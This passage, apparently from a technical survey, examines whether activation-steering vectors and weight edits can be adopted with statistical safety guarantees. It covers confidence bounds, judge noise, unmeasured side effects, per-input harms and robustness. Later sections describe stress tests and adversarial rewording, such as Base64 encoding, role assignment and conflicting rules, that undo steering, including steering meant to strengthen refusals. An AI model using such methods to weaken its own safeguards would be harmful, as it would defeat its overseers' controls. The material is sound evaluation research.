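The coding result passes easily. On logic questions with Mistral, the average gain is 0.99 points, less than the spread between runs. If the results follow a normal distribution, about one search in four would produce a vector that is worse than no steering. Someone who runs the search once cannot tell from the average whether their vector is worse than no steering.

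Five runs give a better estimate of the average than one. The standard deviation of that average is 1.51/√5, or 0.68, but the lower bound is still negative, at −0.4. The developer will deploy one vector, not the average of five, so the bound of −2.0 is more relevant. Neither bound includes the error from using a limited set of test questions.

The last row comes from an experiment in which Han and colleagues added less relevant directions to the search. They conclude that their method tolerates such additions, and the average over five reasoning tasks fell by only about one point. However, performance on logic fell below that of the unsteered model. Averaging across tasks can obscure a loss like this, just as averaging across runs can obscure a bad run.

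The Gaussian process in Steer2Adapt produces a mean and a standard deviation for the penalised score on 12 fixed examples. A lower bound could be computed from these, but it would apply only to those examples. Once the search has tried a setting, the standard deviation there is close to zero, however badly the vector might do on other questions. To decide whether to adopt a vector, the developer needs a lower bound on its performance on new questions.

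The score also did not measure general language ability. Han and colleagues tested nine of their vectors on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, and accuracy fell by 2.4% on average. It fell by more than 2% for five of the nine.

### Noise from prompts, sampling and judges

Some of the noise in steering trials is easy to remove. Steer2Adapt reads the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling text. GRACE always takes the most likely next token and uses the same 100 questions in every trial. Repeated trials then agree closely, but the results still depend on the choice of questions. A setting that happens to suit GRACE's 100 questions will keep its advantage however often the developer repeats the trial.

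Judging models add another shared error. Robertson and colleagues had three of them grade the same 88,000 answers. The average score for the presence of a concept was 59 from Gemma 3 12B, 48 from GPT 4.1 mini and 40 from Nova 2 Lite. Subtracting the unsteered model's score probably doesn't remove this difference. It would if each judge were too generous by a fixed amount, but every judge should give close to zero to an unsteered answer that doesn't mention the concept. The measured gain then depends on the judge, and more trials with the same judge won't correct the error.

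The judges agreed more on which settings were best. All three chose the same setting for 9 of the 20 concepts, two agreed for another 7, and all three differed for the remaining 4. Even then, the best scores they found were similar relative to those for other concepts. This is reassuring for a search that only needs a good setting, but less so for a safety threshold, which depends on the actual value of the score.

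Coherence is a particular problem. The judges' average coherence scores correlated at 0.97, but their rankings of the settings correlated at only 0.52 to 0.76. Most settings scored between 90 and 100, with many ties, so the 0.97 mainly reflects agreement about which settings had collapsed. Judges like these can detect a collapse, but applying a tolerance of 2 points requires fine distinctions on which they disagree.

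The noise also varies with strength. Suppose a judge marks each answer as either fluent or broken, and a share p of the answers is broken. With n answers, the standard deviation of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 answers this is 2 percentage points when 2% of answers are broken, and 7 when half are. The noise is therefore greatest around the middle of the S-shaped curve, where fluency is falling fastest. A developer who estimates the noise at low strengths will trust the measurements too much as the search approaches dangerous settings.

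A Gaussian process can handle noise that differs between trials if the developer replaces s²I in the earlier formulas with a diagonal matrix that has a separate noise variance for each trial. The developer can estimate each variance from the variation among that trial's graded answers, but the estimate needs a lower limit. If none of 50 answers is broken, the estimated variance is zero, although the true rate of broken answers could plausibly be as high as 6%. Alternatively, the developer can use the fixed range of the grades to set a safe upper limit on the noise, but this makes the bounds wider.

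More careful noise estimates don't help if the judge makes different mistakes at high steering strengths. Hundia and colleagues point out that a judge may mistake gibberish for the target behaviour, for example by scoring it as hallucination. The target score can then rise as the model's answers become incoherent. They therefore discard any setting at which more than four of 32 answers are non-fluent.

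### Changes to the weights

The rule uses the unsteered model as both a starting point and a fallback, so it works best with interventions that the developer can increase smoothly from zero and later remove. Adding a vector to the activations meets both conditions. Clamping, which holds a sparse-autoencoder feature at a fixed value, is easy to switch off but has no natural zero, because even a low fixed value changes the model whenever the feature would have been higher. The developer can create a zero by moving the feature only a fraction of the way to the fixed value and increasing that fraction from zero.

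A scaled weight difference, θ + λτ, also starts from the unsteered model at λ = 0. If it changes a single layer, its effect on that layer's output is proportional to λ. If it changes two successive layers, the effects multiply. Ignoring everything between them, the combined computation is

(W₂ + λD₂)(W₁ + λD₁) = W₂W₁ + λ(D₂W₁ + W₂D₁) + λ²D₂D₁

The last term is negligible at small λ but can dominate at larger values. Changing dozens of layers adds still higher powers of λ, so cautious early trials may not show how fast the effects will grow. However, the measured response looks manageable, at least on small models, where Xu and colleagues found the same pattern for weight updates as for steering vectors. A Gaussian process that suits steering strength should therefore often suit λ too.

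Low-rank updates are a compact kind of weight difference. The developer stores two narrow tables, A and B, whose product BA is the change, instead of a full table D of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers. With a rank of 8, this takes about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Multiplying BA by λ scales the update by λ, but multiplying both A and B by λ scales it by λ². The operator can switch the update off for a single request, as with a steering vector, but only if the two tables are kept separate from the original weights rather than merged into them.

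Direct edits are a worse fit for a Gaussian process. They change particular weights so that the model gives a new answer to a question, such as who runs a company. The developer can multiply such an edit by λ, but as λ increases, the model keeps giving the old answer until the new one becomes more likely, so the target score for one fact jumps from 0 to 1. The log-probability of the new answer would be a smoother measure. Side effects may still grow gradually with λ, and a developer can model those as they would for other weight changes.

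| Intervention | Can it grow smoothly from zero? | How can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added to activations | Yes | Switch it off, even for one request |
| Clamped feature | Only if moved part of the way | Switch it off, even for one request |
| Scaled weight difference | Yes, though effects can accelerate | Restore the saved weights |
| Low-rank update, kept separate | Yes | Switch it off, even for one request |
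| Low-rank update, merged | Yes | Restore the saved weights |
| Direct edit | Side effects may, but the new answer appears suddenly | Restore the saved weights |

Subtracting a weight change is less reliable than restoring a saved copy, because computers round the result. In bfloat16, a common number format for language models, the numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. Adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 therefore has no effect, and larger changes may not cancel exactly when the developer subtracts them. Rounding can also make the response change in steps when λ is very small.

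Repeated edits are harder to undo selectively. If the developer calculates a second edit with the first already in place, subtracting the first leaves a combination that nobody has tested. The safe course is to remove edits in reverse order, or to restore the original weights and test the remaining edits again.

The side effects of weight edits can also add up faster than separate tests suggest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' reason for expecting a quadratic loss applies to weights too. Suppose ten edits each lower a quality score by 0.2 points when tested alone, and the loss is proportional to the square of the total change. If the edits don't interact, together they lower the score by 2 points. If they all push the weights the same way, the total change is ten times as large as that from one edit, and the score falls by 20 points.

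## Side effects that are measured and side effects that are not

A safety threshold protects only the behaviours that the developer scores, and most steering experiments score few besides the target. Three studies from 2026 scored a much wider range of behaviours, and all found widespread side effects.

### What broad tests find

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of getting a model to bring a chosen concept into its answers, including steering vectors, fine-tuning and plain prompting. They tested the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Of the 15 metrics in their test suite, SteerScope, 11 cover side effects such as lost fluency, wrong answers to knowledge and mathematics questions, social bias and needless refusals. SteerScope expresses each loss as a share of the metric's range and averages the 11 results.

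No activation method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects. A-PSR, which trains a vector to imitate the effect of a prompt, raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but the eleven side-effect metrics worsened by an average of 12% of their range. At least one metric must have worsened by at least 12% of its range, so this setting would fail any rule that limits the loss on each metric to, say, 2%.

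The average depends on how much each metric counts, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, no other method beat prompting in at least 99.8% of them. When the weights were drawn so that a few metrics could dominate, this fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Some loss is likely in this task, because a model that works an unrelated concept into every answer will drift off the question, but prompting faced the same task. A developer could therefore use the prompted model as a second reference, and adopt a vector only if it also beats a prompt written for the same purpose.

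Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, concentrated on behaviours that matter for safety. They applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to weaken refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and measured the results on 18 datasets. Their figure for side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square change over the n datasets outside the target:

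√( (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² )

Steering hardly changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2% in every case. It had a much larger effect on moral and political judgements and on social behaviours, such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep chatting. Entanglement on these was above 10% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% for the other two models, and the worst loss on a social behaviour was 76%. Developers who check for side effects only with reasoning benchmarks are therefore testing the area that steering affects least.

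Some of these changes don't fit the no-worse rule. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 28% to the left on one model and up to 25% to the right on another. Neither direction is a loss in itself, so the developer needs to limit the change in both directions, by requiring its lower confidence bound to be above −ε and its upper bound to be below +ε. Entanglement squares the changes, so it counts an improvement as much as a loss, and a developer can't compare it directly with a tolerance for losses.

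### Steering 67 behaviours one at a time

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how steering each of 67 behaviours affects all the others. The behaviours include explaining code clearly, showing empathy and being strict about risky requests. They used three models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

For each behaviour, they built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They then found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, over which perplexity rose by at most 20% and the text did not become too repetitive. At each of five strengths in that range, the model wrote four answers to each of 96 prompts, or 1,920 answers per vector and about 128,000 per model. A judging model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight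 line to the score as a function of strength. The side effect is the average slope multiplied by the width of the range. They counted only vectors that reliably changed their own target behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors on the three models.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest were more than one point. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects don't come from disturbing the model in general. But the scores do depend on the judge. A second judging model ranked the answers much as the first did, but a human rater met the study's standard for agreement on only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked.

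The straight lines fitted fairly well. A test for curvature rejected them in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but allowing for a curve explained only a little more of the variation. Such nearly linear effects suit a Gaussian process, but the finding applies only to the range in which text stays sound, so it doesn't cover the abrupt collapses that stronger steering can cause. Linearity also makes cautious trials less informative, because a side effect at a tenth of the range is a tenth as large and takes about a hundred times as many answers to detect.

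Side effects between two behaviours often depended on which one was steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be thorough made it disclose its uncertainty more, while steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. The angle between two steering vectors, which is commonly used to compare them, can't predict these opposite effects because it is the same in both directions. Even the best version of this check explained at most 23% of the variance. A vector nearly perpendicular to the one for refusals may therefore still weaken refusals.

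On each model, a single pattern, running from elaborate to terse, explained about 64% of the variance in side effects, while response length alone explained at most 19%. Vectors that make a model take more initiative also make it give more examples, build up explanations in stages, and write in a less punchy style.

### Two worlds with the same data

Even 67 behaviours are a small part of what a language model does. Suppose a developer measures how a vector affects needless refusals, fluency and arithmetic, but never asks the model about medicine. The vector could leave medical answers unchanged or make them much worse, with the same effect on the measured behaviours in either case. Any given set of trial results would then be equally likely in both cases.

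Any rule for adopting the vector can use only those results, and perhaps some random choices, so it adopts the vector with the same probability in both worlds. If the developer wants at most a 5% chance of adopting it in the harmful world, the rule must also reject a good vector at least 95% of the time in the harmless world. Without a further assumption, a rule can protect unmeasured behaviours only by almost never adopting anything. More trials of the same metrics don't help, and neither does choosing the trials cleverly, because each choice can depend only on earlier results.

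Suppose the developer includes the medical score in the Gaussian process without measuring it, gives it a prior standard deviation of 10 points, and treats it as independent of the other scores. Its lower bound with β = 2 starts at −20 and is still −20 after a thousand trials. A correlation with a score that the developer has measured exactly and found unchanged would raise the bound, but the correlation would have to be about 0.995 to meet a tolerance of 2 points. Leaving the medical score out of the model removes the bound from the calculations, but this amounts to assuming that the vector has no effect on medical answers. The version of SafeOpt with several constraints has the same limit, since its safety guarantee covers only the constraints it is given.

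SteerScope includes a case in which a reasonable set of English-only tests would have missed a large side effect, however many trials it included. Yang and colleagues ran 13 methods on the smaller Gemma model with the same prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A plain difference-of-means vector raised the target concept by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages, but it reduced relevance to the question by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages. For 11 of the 13 methods, relevance fell more outside English.

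If the developer stores only the scores, nobody can recover anything else about the trials. If the developer also keeps the answers, a judge can later grade them for a behaviour that nobody had thought of, without new trials. The two worlds would then have to agree on the full text of the answers, which rules out many harmful worlds, but not those where the harm occurs only on prompts the developer never used.

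Taken on its own, this argument would forbid every change to a model, including a new system prompt. Developers make such changes anyway because they think the harmful world is unlikely. This can be reasonable, but their confidence then comes from their beliefs about models and not from the trials, so a lower confidence bound on the measured scores doesn't include it. The unsteered model is exempt because its gain is zero on every behaviour, measured or not. That is a reason to keep it as the default, although it may have serious faults.

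### What an assumption could buy

If a few patterns account for all side effects, a developer can measure some behaviours and calculate the rest. Suppose that, with earlier vectors, the score for giving examples always rose by 0.8 points when the score for initiative rose by 1. A new vector that raises initiative by 0.5 should then raise examples by 0.4, so the developer doesn't need to measure the examples score. If five patterns accounted for every side effect, five well-chosen and precise measurements would be enough to calculate the change in every other behaviour.

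The pattern that Ong and colleagues found is too weak for this. If it explains 64% of the variance, the remaining 36% leaves a standard deviation 60% as large as before, even when the developer knows exactly how strongly the vector follows the pattern. If side effects on some behaviour have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, knowing the pattern reduces it to 0.24, and with β = 2 the lower bound is still 0.48 points below the forecast. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of its original size would require patterns that explain 99% of the variance.

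Removing the pattern left about half of the significant side effects largely unchanged. The pattern is also least helpful for safety behaviours, where a developer would most want it. On both Gemma models, it accounted for only 41% to 43% of the squared effects on four core safety behaviours, compared with about 70% over all behaviours. On Qwen, the figure for the safety behaviours was 60%, so a developer can't assume the relationship is the same across model families.

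A different assumption is that no side effect differs from its forecast by more than some amount, which could be set from past vectors. Suppose the developer tests a forecasting formula on 52 vectors that weren't used to fit it, and records each vector's largest error across all the behaviours. If the new vector is a random draw from the same source, the chance that its largest error exceeds all 52 is 1 in 53, or about 2%. The largest of the 52 errors can therefore serve as a limit that covers all the behaviours together and needs no kernel. However, a search picks vectors for their high scores, not at random, and perhaps at strengths that nobody has used before, so they may have unusual side effects. The limit could also be so large that no vector would pass.

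Both assumptions need past measurements of the behaviour in question. They can save a developer from measuring all 67 behaviours for every vector, but the formula cannot include a behaviour that nobody has ever scored.

### Limiting how far the output may change

A limit on how much steering changes the model's output covers every behaviour that shows in the text, including those nobody has thought of. For a given prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the steered model gives the complete answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the unsteered model does. The total variation distance between them is

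TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

with the sum over all possible answers. It is the amount of probability that steering moves from some answers to others. Now take any score f(y) that lies between a and b. Since P and Q each add up to 1, subtracting the constant a from the score doesn't affect the difference between the two expected scores:

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = Σ (f(y) − a)(P(y) − Q(y))

Answers that steering makes less likely contribute zero or less to this sum, so leaving them out can only increase it. For the others, f(y) − a is at most b − a, and the differences P(y) − Q(y) add up to TV. The same steps with P and Q exchanged give the limit in the other direction, so

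|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ (b − a) × TV

If the distance is 0.02, no score from 0 to 100 can change by more than 2 points, whether it grades medical advice, politeness or anything else a reader could judge from the answer. The two-worlds argument then no longer applies, because the developer's measurement limits the change in all these behaviours at once.

Small changes at each token build up. If steering moves at most 0.1% of the probability at any token, and the steered and unsteered models write side by side, choosing the same token as often as their probabilities allow, the chance that their texts still match after n tokens is at least 0.999ⁿ. The distance between their distributions of complete answers is therefore at most 1 − 0.999ⁿ. On a scale of 0 to 100, this limit is 0.1 for a one-token answer, 9.5 for 100 tokens and 63 for 1,000.

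Developers more often measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, they let the steered model write some answers, compute the log-probability that each model assigns to every token, and average the difference. This needs no judge. The divergences at successive tokens add up to that of the whole answer, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that TV is at most √(KL/2). With an average divergence of κ per token, a score from 0 to 100 can therefore change by at most 100√(nκ/2) points:

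| Average KL per token | 1 token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 71 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.001 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 22 | 71 |
| 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 7.1 |

Siu and colleagues used a filter of this kind, discarding any setting whose KL divergence for the first token after the prompt, averaged over a set of ordinary instructions, was above 0.1. By the formula, this limits the average change in any score that depends only on that token to 22 points, but it does not limit the change in scores that depend on longer answers. To guarantee a change of at most 2 points for 200-token answers, the average KL divergence per token would have to be at most 0.000004, which is 25,000 times stricter.

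The formula is demanding because it assumes the worst about every change, even replacing "big" with "large". The loose filter was still useful in practice. Without it, entanglement often more than doubled for two of the three kinds of target. Part of that increase probably came from stronger steering, since the search also chose settings with a larger effect on the target. A developer can treat a high divergence as a warning, but a divergence of 0.1 is no guarantee about unmeasured behaviours.

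A limit low enough to give a guarantee would often rule out the benefit too. If a vector makes a model answer 80% of harmless requests instead of 60%, the inequality requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.2 on those requests. The limit then can't guarantee that any other score on those requests changes by less than 20 points out of 100. Divergence limits make more sense on inputs where the vector isn't supposed to have any effect.

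A simpler way to get a guarantee for such inputs is to leave the vector off. Conditional steering applies a vector only when the prompt's activations resemble those of a target set. If this check runs once, on the prompt, and turns the vector on for at most 1% of ordinary requests, the rest get exactly the unsteered model. The average of any score from 0 to 100 over all ordinary requests can therefore change by at most 1 point, however long the answers are. The developer can measure the check's error rate on live traffic without steering any responses, by recording when it would have turned the vector on. If that never happens in 3,000 independent ordinary requests, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

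This limits the average over all ordinary requests, so the few that trigger the gate by mistake could still get very bad answers. It also gives no protection on the requests the vector is meant for. In Siu and colleagues' tests, conditional steering usually reduced side effects compared with unfiltered steering, but it did badly when the target was bias, because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones and the gate opened too often.

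### Forecasts for choosing what to measure

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering. For each model, they used between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers to learn a probe for each behaviour and a matrix W. The probe is a list of weights r that estimates the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. W predicts that later layer's activations from those at the layer where the vector is added. The forecast for a vector v is the dot product of Wv and r, and a negative value means that steering should weaken the behaviour. Since the vector and the probe play different roles, the forecast effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from that of steering B on A.

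For the 10% of side effects with the strongest forecasts, the method predicted the direction correctly 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been correct 50% to 58% of the time. The method was only 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate than comparing vectors by their angle, and that difference could have been chance. However, the method also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

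An error rate of 22% to 32% is far above the 5% or less that a safety guarantee usually aims for. Missed side effects matter even more than these errors, and the flagged tenth of pairs contained only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of actual side effects. Flagging half of all pairs raised this share to between 62% and 69%. A developer who sees no warning for a behaviour therefore learns very little about whether it is safe.

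Forecasts this weak would also add little to a Gaussian process. Their rank correlation with the measured side effects was between 0.27 and 0.39. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, using the forecast as the prior mean would shrink the prior standard deviation by at most 8%. This would move a bound of −20 by less than two points, not counting the shift in the mean.

The forecasts are more useful for deciding what to measure next. A random tenth of the pairs would contain about 10% of the largest effects, and using the forecasts to choose the pairs finds roughly twice as many. For the largest effects that the forecasts flagged, the predicted direction was right at least 90% of the time, which helps the developer decide whether to look for a loss or an improvement.

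Past measurements are even better than the forecast at finding large effects, because some behaviours move under almost any vector. When Ong and colleagues ranked behaviours by how much they had moved under other vectors, 42% to 54% of the top five were among the most affected tenth, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. A sensible order would be to measure the behaviours that usually move, then those the forecast flags as likely losses, and then a random sample of the rest to show how much the first two lists miss. Behaviours where failure would be serious, such as refusing dangerous requests, should be measured whatever the forecast. Each extra metric also raises the chance of a false alarm, which the final test has to allow for.

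### Reducing side effects at the source

A developer can also try to build a vector that does less damage. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the observation that some directions in activation space are busier than others. Their method, COAST, fixes how closely the steered activation must align with the target direction and keeps its length unchanged. Among the activations that meet both conditions, it looks for the one with the smallest value of

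(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the original activation, x is the steered one, and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. A move along a direction that ordinary text uses heavily costs more.

A small example shows how this can help. It ignores the fixed length and has only two directions, each with an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.8. Moving the activation by 1 along the first direction gives a penalty of 1. Moving it by 1 along the first and by −0.8 along the second gives a penalty of 1 − 1.28 + 0.64, or 0.36, even though the total distance is greater. The movement along the second direction cancels most of the first movement's effect on features that depend on both directions.

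On Qwen 2.5 14B, this measure predicted damage well, and its correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than ordinary vector addition did for the same effect on the target. But most of that advantage seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed. A simple rotation towards the target also keeps the length fixed, and on four models COAST's average accuracy differed from the rotation's by between −0.25 and +0.33 percentage points.

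The cost can also miss side effects in rare situations, because Σ is an average over ordinary text and a feature that is active only in those situations adds almost nothing to it. A vector could have a low cost and still disrupt the model's response to a rare but dangerous request. Nguyen and colleagues let a developer give chosen features extra weight, but the developer first has to know which features to protect.

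*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) repairs a steering vector after someone has found a side effect. It uses 32 prompts on which the vector should work and 32 on which it causes harm. An optimiser adjusts the vector so that the model's activations at a later layer match those of the model steered with the original vector on the first set, and those of the unsteered model on the second. A weight λ sets the balance between the two aims, and the vector keeps its original length.

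They first used this on vectors for unrelated traits that also weakened refusals. The repaired vectors kept most of the intended effect and brought refusals back to about the unsteered level. The opposite problem was harder to fix. A vector that made Qwen 2.5 7B refuse more harmful requests also cut the share of harmless requests it answered fully from 56% to 38%. The repaired vector raised that share to 61% but kept only about a quarter of the intended reduction in harmful answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the repaired vector kept half of the reduction in harmful answers and recovered less than half of the lost helpfulness. The developer still has to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

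The method needs prompts on which the side effect appears, so it can't repair a side effect that nobody has noticed. It can also fail when the target and the side effect are hard to separate. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of steering a model to answer in another language. Its refusals should then be in that language too, but matching them to the unsteered model's refusals pulls them back towards English. Each repair also produces a new vector, so the developer has to retest the other behaviours.

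### Harms that appear later

All the scores so far come from single answers, but some harms take longer to appear. A flattering answer may please a user today and lead to a bad decision next month. Small losses can also compound when a model works as an agent on a task with many steps. Suppose steering adds a 1% chance at each step of a mistake that ruins the task. A score for single steps would fall by one point out of 100, within a tolerance of 2. Over 50 steps, the chance of avoiding such a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The developer should therefore score complete tasks and set the tolerance for the whole task.

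*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from agents steered with vectors built from past successes and failures. In a simulated online shop, one type of fixed vector lowered the average reward on all three models, from 32 to 14, from 45 to 26 and from 46 to 21. The same type of vector raised one model's success rate on household tasks from 40% to 47%. Vectors chosen afresh for each task raised the shopping reward on all three models, so steering itself didn't cause the drop. The experiment doesn't show whether errors built up over many steps or the vector was wrong for shopping from the start.

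Delay is another problem for a search on live users. If a harm takes 30 days to show and the search runs one trial a day, it will run about 30 trials before the first result is complete. SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, so the developer would need to add a rule for withdrawing settings when late results show harm. Switching off a vector stops new steered text, but earlier steered text remains in ongoing conversations and in files an agent has written, and users may already have acted on its advice.

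The same early score can be followed by different later scores, so a developer who wants to use an early score in place of a later one can either assume that the two are correlated or wait for the later one. The developer could make a fair comparison by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the unsteered model for longer than the expected delay before side effects appear, but the steered group would already have suffered any harm the comparison revealed.

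## Interventions that help on average and harm on some inputs

Suppose a steering vector raises the score by 5 points on 90% of inputs and lowers it by 30 points on the other 10%. Its average gain is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = +1.5 points. The gain has a standard deviation of 10.5 points across inputs, so with β = 2 and no other noise, the lower confidence bound on the average gain rises above zero after about 200 prompts. Testing more prompts only makes the developer more confident in adopting the vector, even though it badly damages one answer in ten.

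The bound correctly describes uncertainty about the average, but not the spread between inputs. As trials accumulate, σ(x) shrinks towards zero while the spread stays at 10.5 points. A developer who stores only the average of each trial can't see that spread, but the paired scores for individual prompts show it.

### Inputs that respond the wrong way

Steering vectors often have the opposite of their intended effect on individual inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced the term *anti-steerable* for inputs on which a vector pushes the model away from the target behaviour, and reported that almost half of the inputs in many datasets were anti-steerable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reported a share of about a third overall, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Both papers measured how far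 steering shifts the model's preference between two fixed answers, so the model may still give the same answer to an anti-steerable input, and some of these shifts may be too small to matter.

Stronger steering is not a remedy for prompts that respond weakly. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts barely responded at normal strengths. A much higher strength moved nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

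A difference-of-means vector corrects the model's behaviour on inputs where the wanted behaviour is missing, which partly explains why it helps on some inputs and harms others. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports that adding such a vector often does harm on inputs where the model already behaves as intended. A vector can also encode an incidental feature of its training examples, such as whether the wanted answer was option A or option B.

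Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, asked two 8-billion-parameter models yes/no questions about personality traits and steered them towards the answer that fitted the trait, which was "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. On Llama 3 8B, a method that steered the same layers for every question made the correct answer 10 to 19 percentage points more likely when it was "Yes", but less likely when it was "No". Across 2,400 evaluations on both models, steering one layer turned 12 correct answers wrong. Steering five layers turned 249 correct answers wrong and corrected only 228 wrong ones.

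### Bounds for groups and types of input

If the developer knows which groups of inputs might respond differently, the simplest protection is a separate lower bound for each group. Ten prompts from the harmed group in the opening example would be enough to reveal its loss of 30 points, but ruling out small losses takes more prompts. If the gain varies between prompts in a group with a standard deviation of 10 points, a group with no average change needs about 100 prompts to meet a tolerance of 2 points with β = 2, so twenty such groups need about 2,000. The developer should sample each group separately, because a random sample would need about 10,000 prompts to include 100 from a group that makes up 1% of requests.

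Setting a separate bound for each group of prompts helps only if the harmed prompts are concentrated in some of the groups. If the developer groups prompts by topic and the harmed 10% are spread evenly across topics, the average gain is +1.5 in every topic.

A Gaussian process can instead take the input type as an extra variable, like the contexts in the robot version of SafeOpt. The kernel is a product, as it was for strength and layer, and r is here the assumed correlation between the gains on two types of input. The model then uses results on common types to estimate gains on rare ones, which requires fewer prompts but can mislead. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 10 points, the developer knows that the gain on common inputs is +5, and r is 0.95. The estimated gain on the rare type is then 4.75, with a standard deviation of 3.1 and a lower bound of −1.5. If the developer tolerates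 a loss of 2 points, the vector passes on the rare type before anyone has tested it there, even though its true effect is −30.

Assuming the correlation also saves few prompts. With the same variation of 10 points between prompts, it replaces about nine prompts of the rare type, or about two if r is 0.8. Running those prompts is usually safer. The extra variable is more useful when there are many types with a natural order, such as requests of different lengths, or when each answer needs an expensive human grade.

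### When the inputs change

The gain d(x) is an average over a particular set of inputs. If live requests differ from test prompts, the live gain is a different function, and every trial's estimate of it is off by the same amount. This breaks the assumption that errors are independent and average zero, so more trials don't correct the estimate. The same problem arises when the developer reuses one batch of unsteered answers. In the opening example, the average gain falls from +1.5 to −0.25 if the harmed share of inputs rises from 10% to 15%.

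Group bounds still work when the groups' shares of inputs change, because the developer can recalculate the average with the new shares. They fail when the intervention's effect changes within a group, for example because users word the same request differently.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, test steering in the way a developer would deploy it. They choose one strength for each method on calibration questions and keep it fixed from then on. All the questions are multiple-choice, and the main score is the average probability that the model gives to the target answer. A method has to pass three gates:

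| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | Score of at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model; accuracy at least 0.05 higher; variance across inputs at most 0.02 |
| Capability | Accuracy on general benchmarks falls by at most 0.02 |
| Robustness | Keeps at least 80% of its ordinary score in the worst stress test |

Most of the stress tests present the same questions in another form. They assign the model a role, add a rule that may conflict with the steering, replace the options A and B with 1 and 2, translate the question into Chinese, or encode it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

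The gate results cover two steering methods on four models, tested with questions about refusal. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate, four passed the capability gate and one passed the robustness gate. One combination kept 98% of its score on average over the stress tests but only 65% in the worst one, so the average again hid a failure. Assigning a role raised the score of a difference-of-means vector on Llama 2 13B from 0.75 to 0.86, while a conflicting rule lowered the score on Llama 2 7B from 0.77 to 0.63.

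The Base64 results are weaker evidence than they look, because the models may have been unable to read the questions. Every score under Base64 was between 0.46 and 0.51, which is what guessing between two options would give. The one combination that passed the robustness gate passed because its ordinary score was only 0.58, and a score at the level of guessing is 83% of that. The gate compares the steered model's score with its own ordinary score, so the developer would need the unsteered model's score on the same altered questions to find out whether steering had become worse than doing nothing.

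The control gate's variance limit directly checks for differences between inputs, but it is loose. The limit of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so the vector in the opening example would meet it.

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested four ways of building steering vectors on five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, using yes/no questions about six traits. With the vector and layer fixed, an automatic search changed characters or replaced words in each question to make the target answer as unlikely as possible while keeping the meaning close to the original.

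In the main results, which cover three models and four traits, the search succeeded on 45% to 95% of the questions. The average probability of the target answer started between 0.61 and 0.94 and fell to between 0.14 and 0.28. The final level is partly a result of the stopping rule, which ended the search once the probability dropped below 0.3. The success rates don't measure how often an ordinary typo would have this effect, because the search kept only the most damaging changes.

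A better measure for this purpose is the share of questions on which steering pushes the model the right way, compared with the unsteered model on the same wording of the question. When the questions were reworded, this share fell from 97% to 52% on one trait for a difference-of-means vector on Llama 3.2 3B, and from 74% to 10% for another type of vector on Qwen3 14B. In several other cases it stayed at about 50%, because the vector had pushed the model the right way on only half of the original questions.

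When Le and Le reworded the examples used to build the vectors, the layer chosen by an automatic method also shifted, by as many as 20 layers. Building vectors from the reworded examples restored some of the lost effect for two of the four methods, mainly on the larger models.

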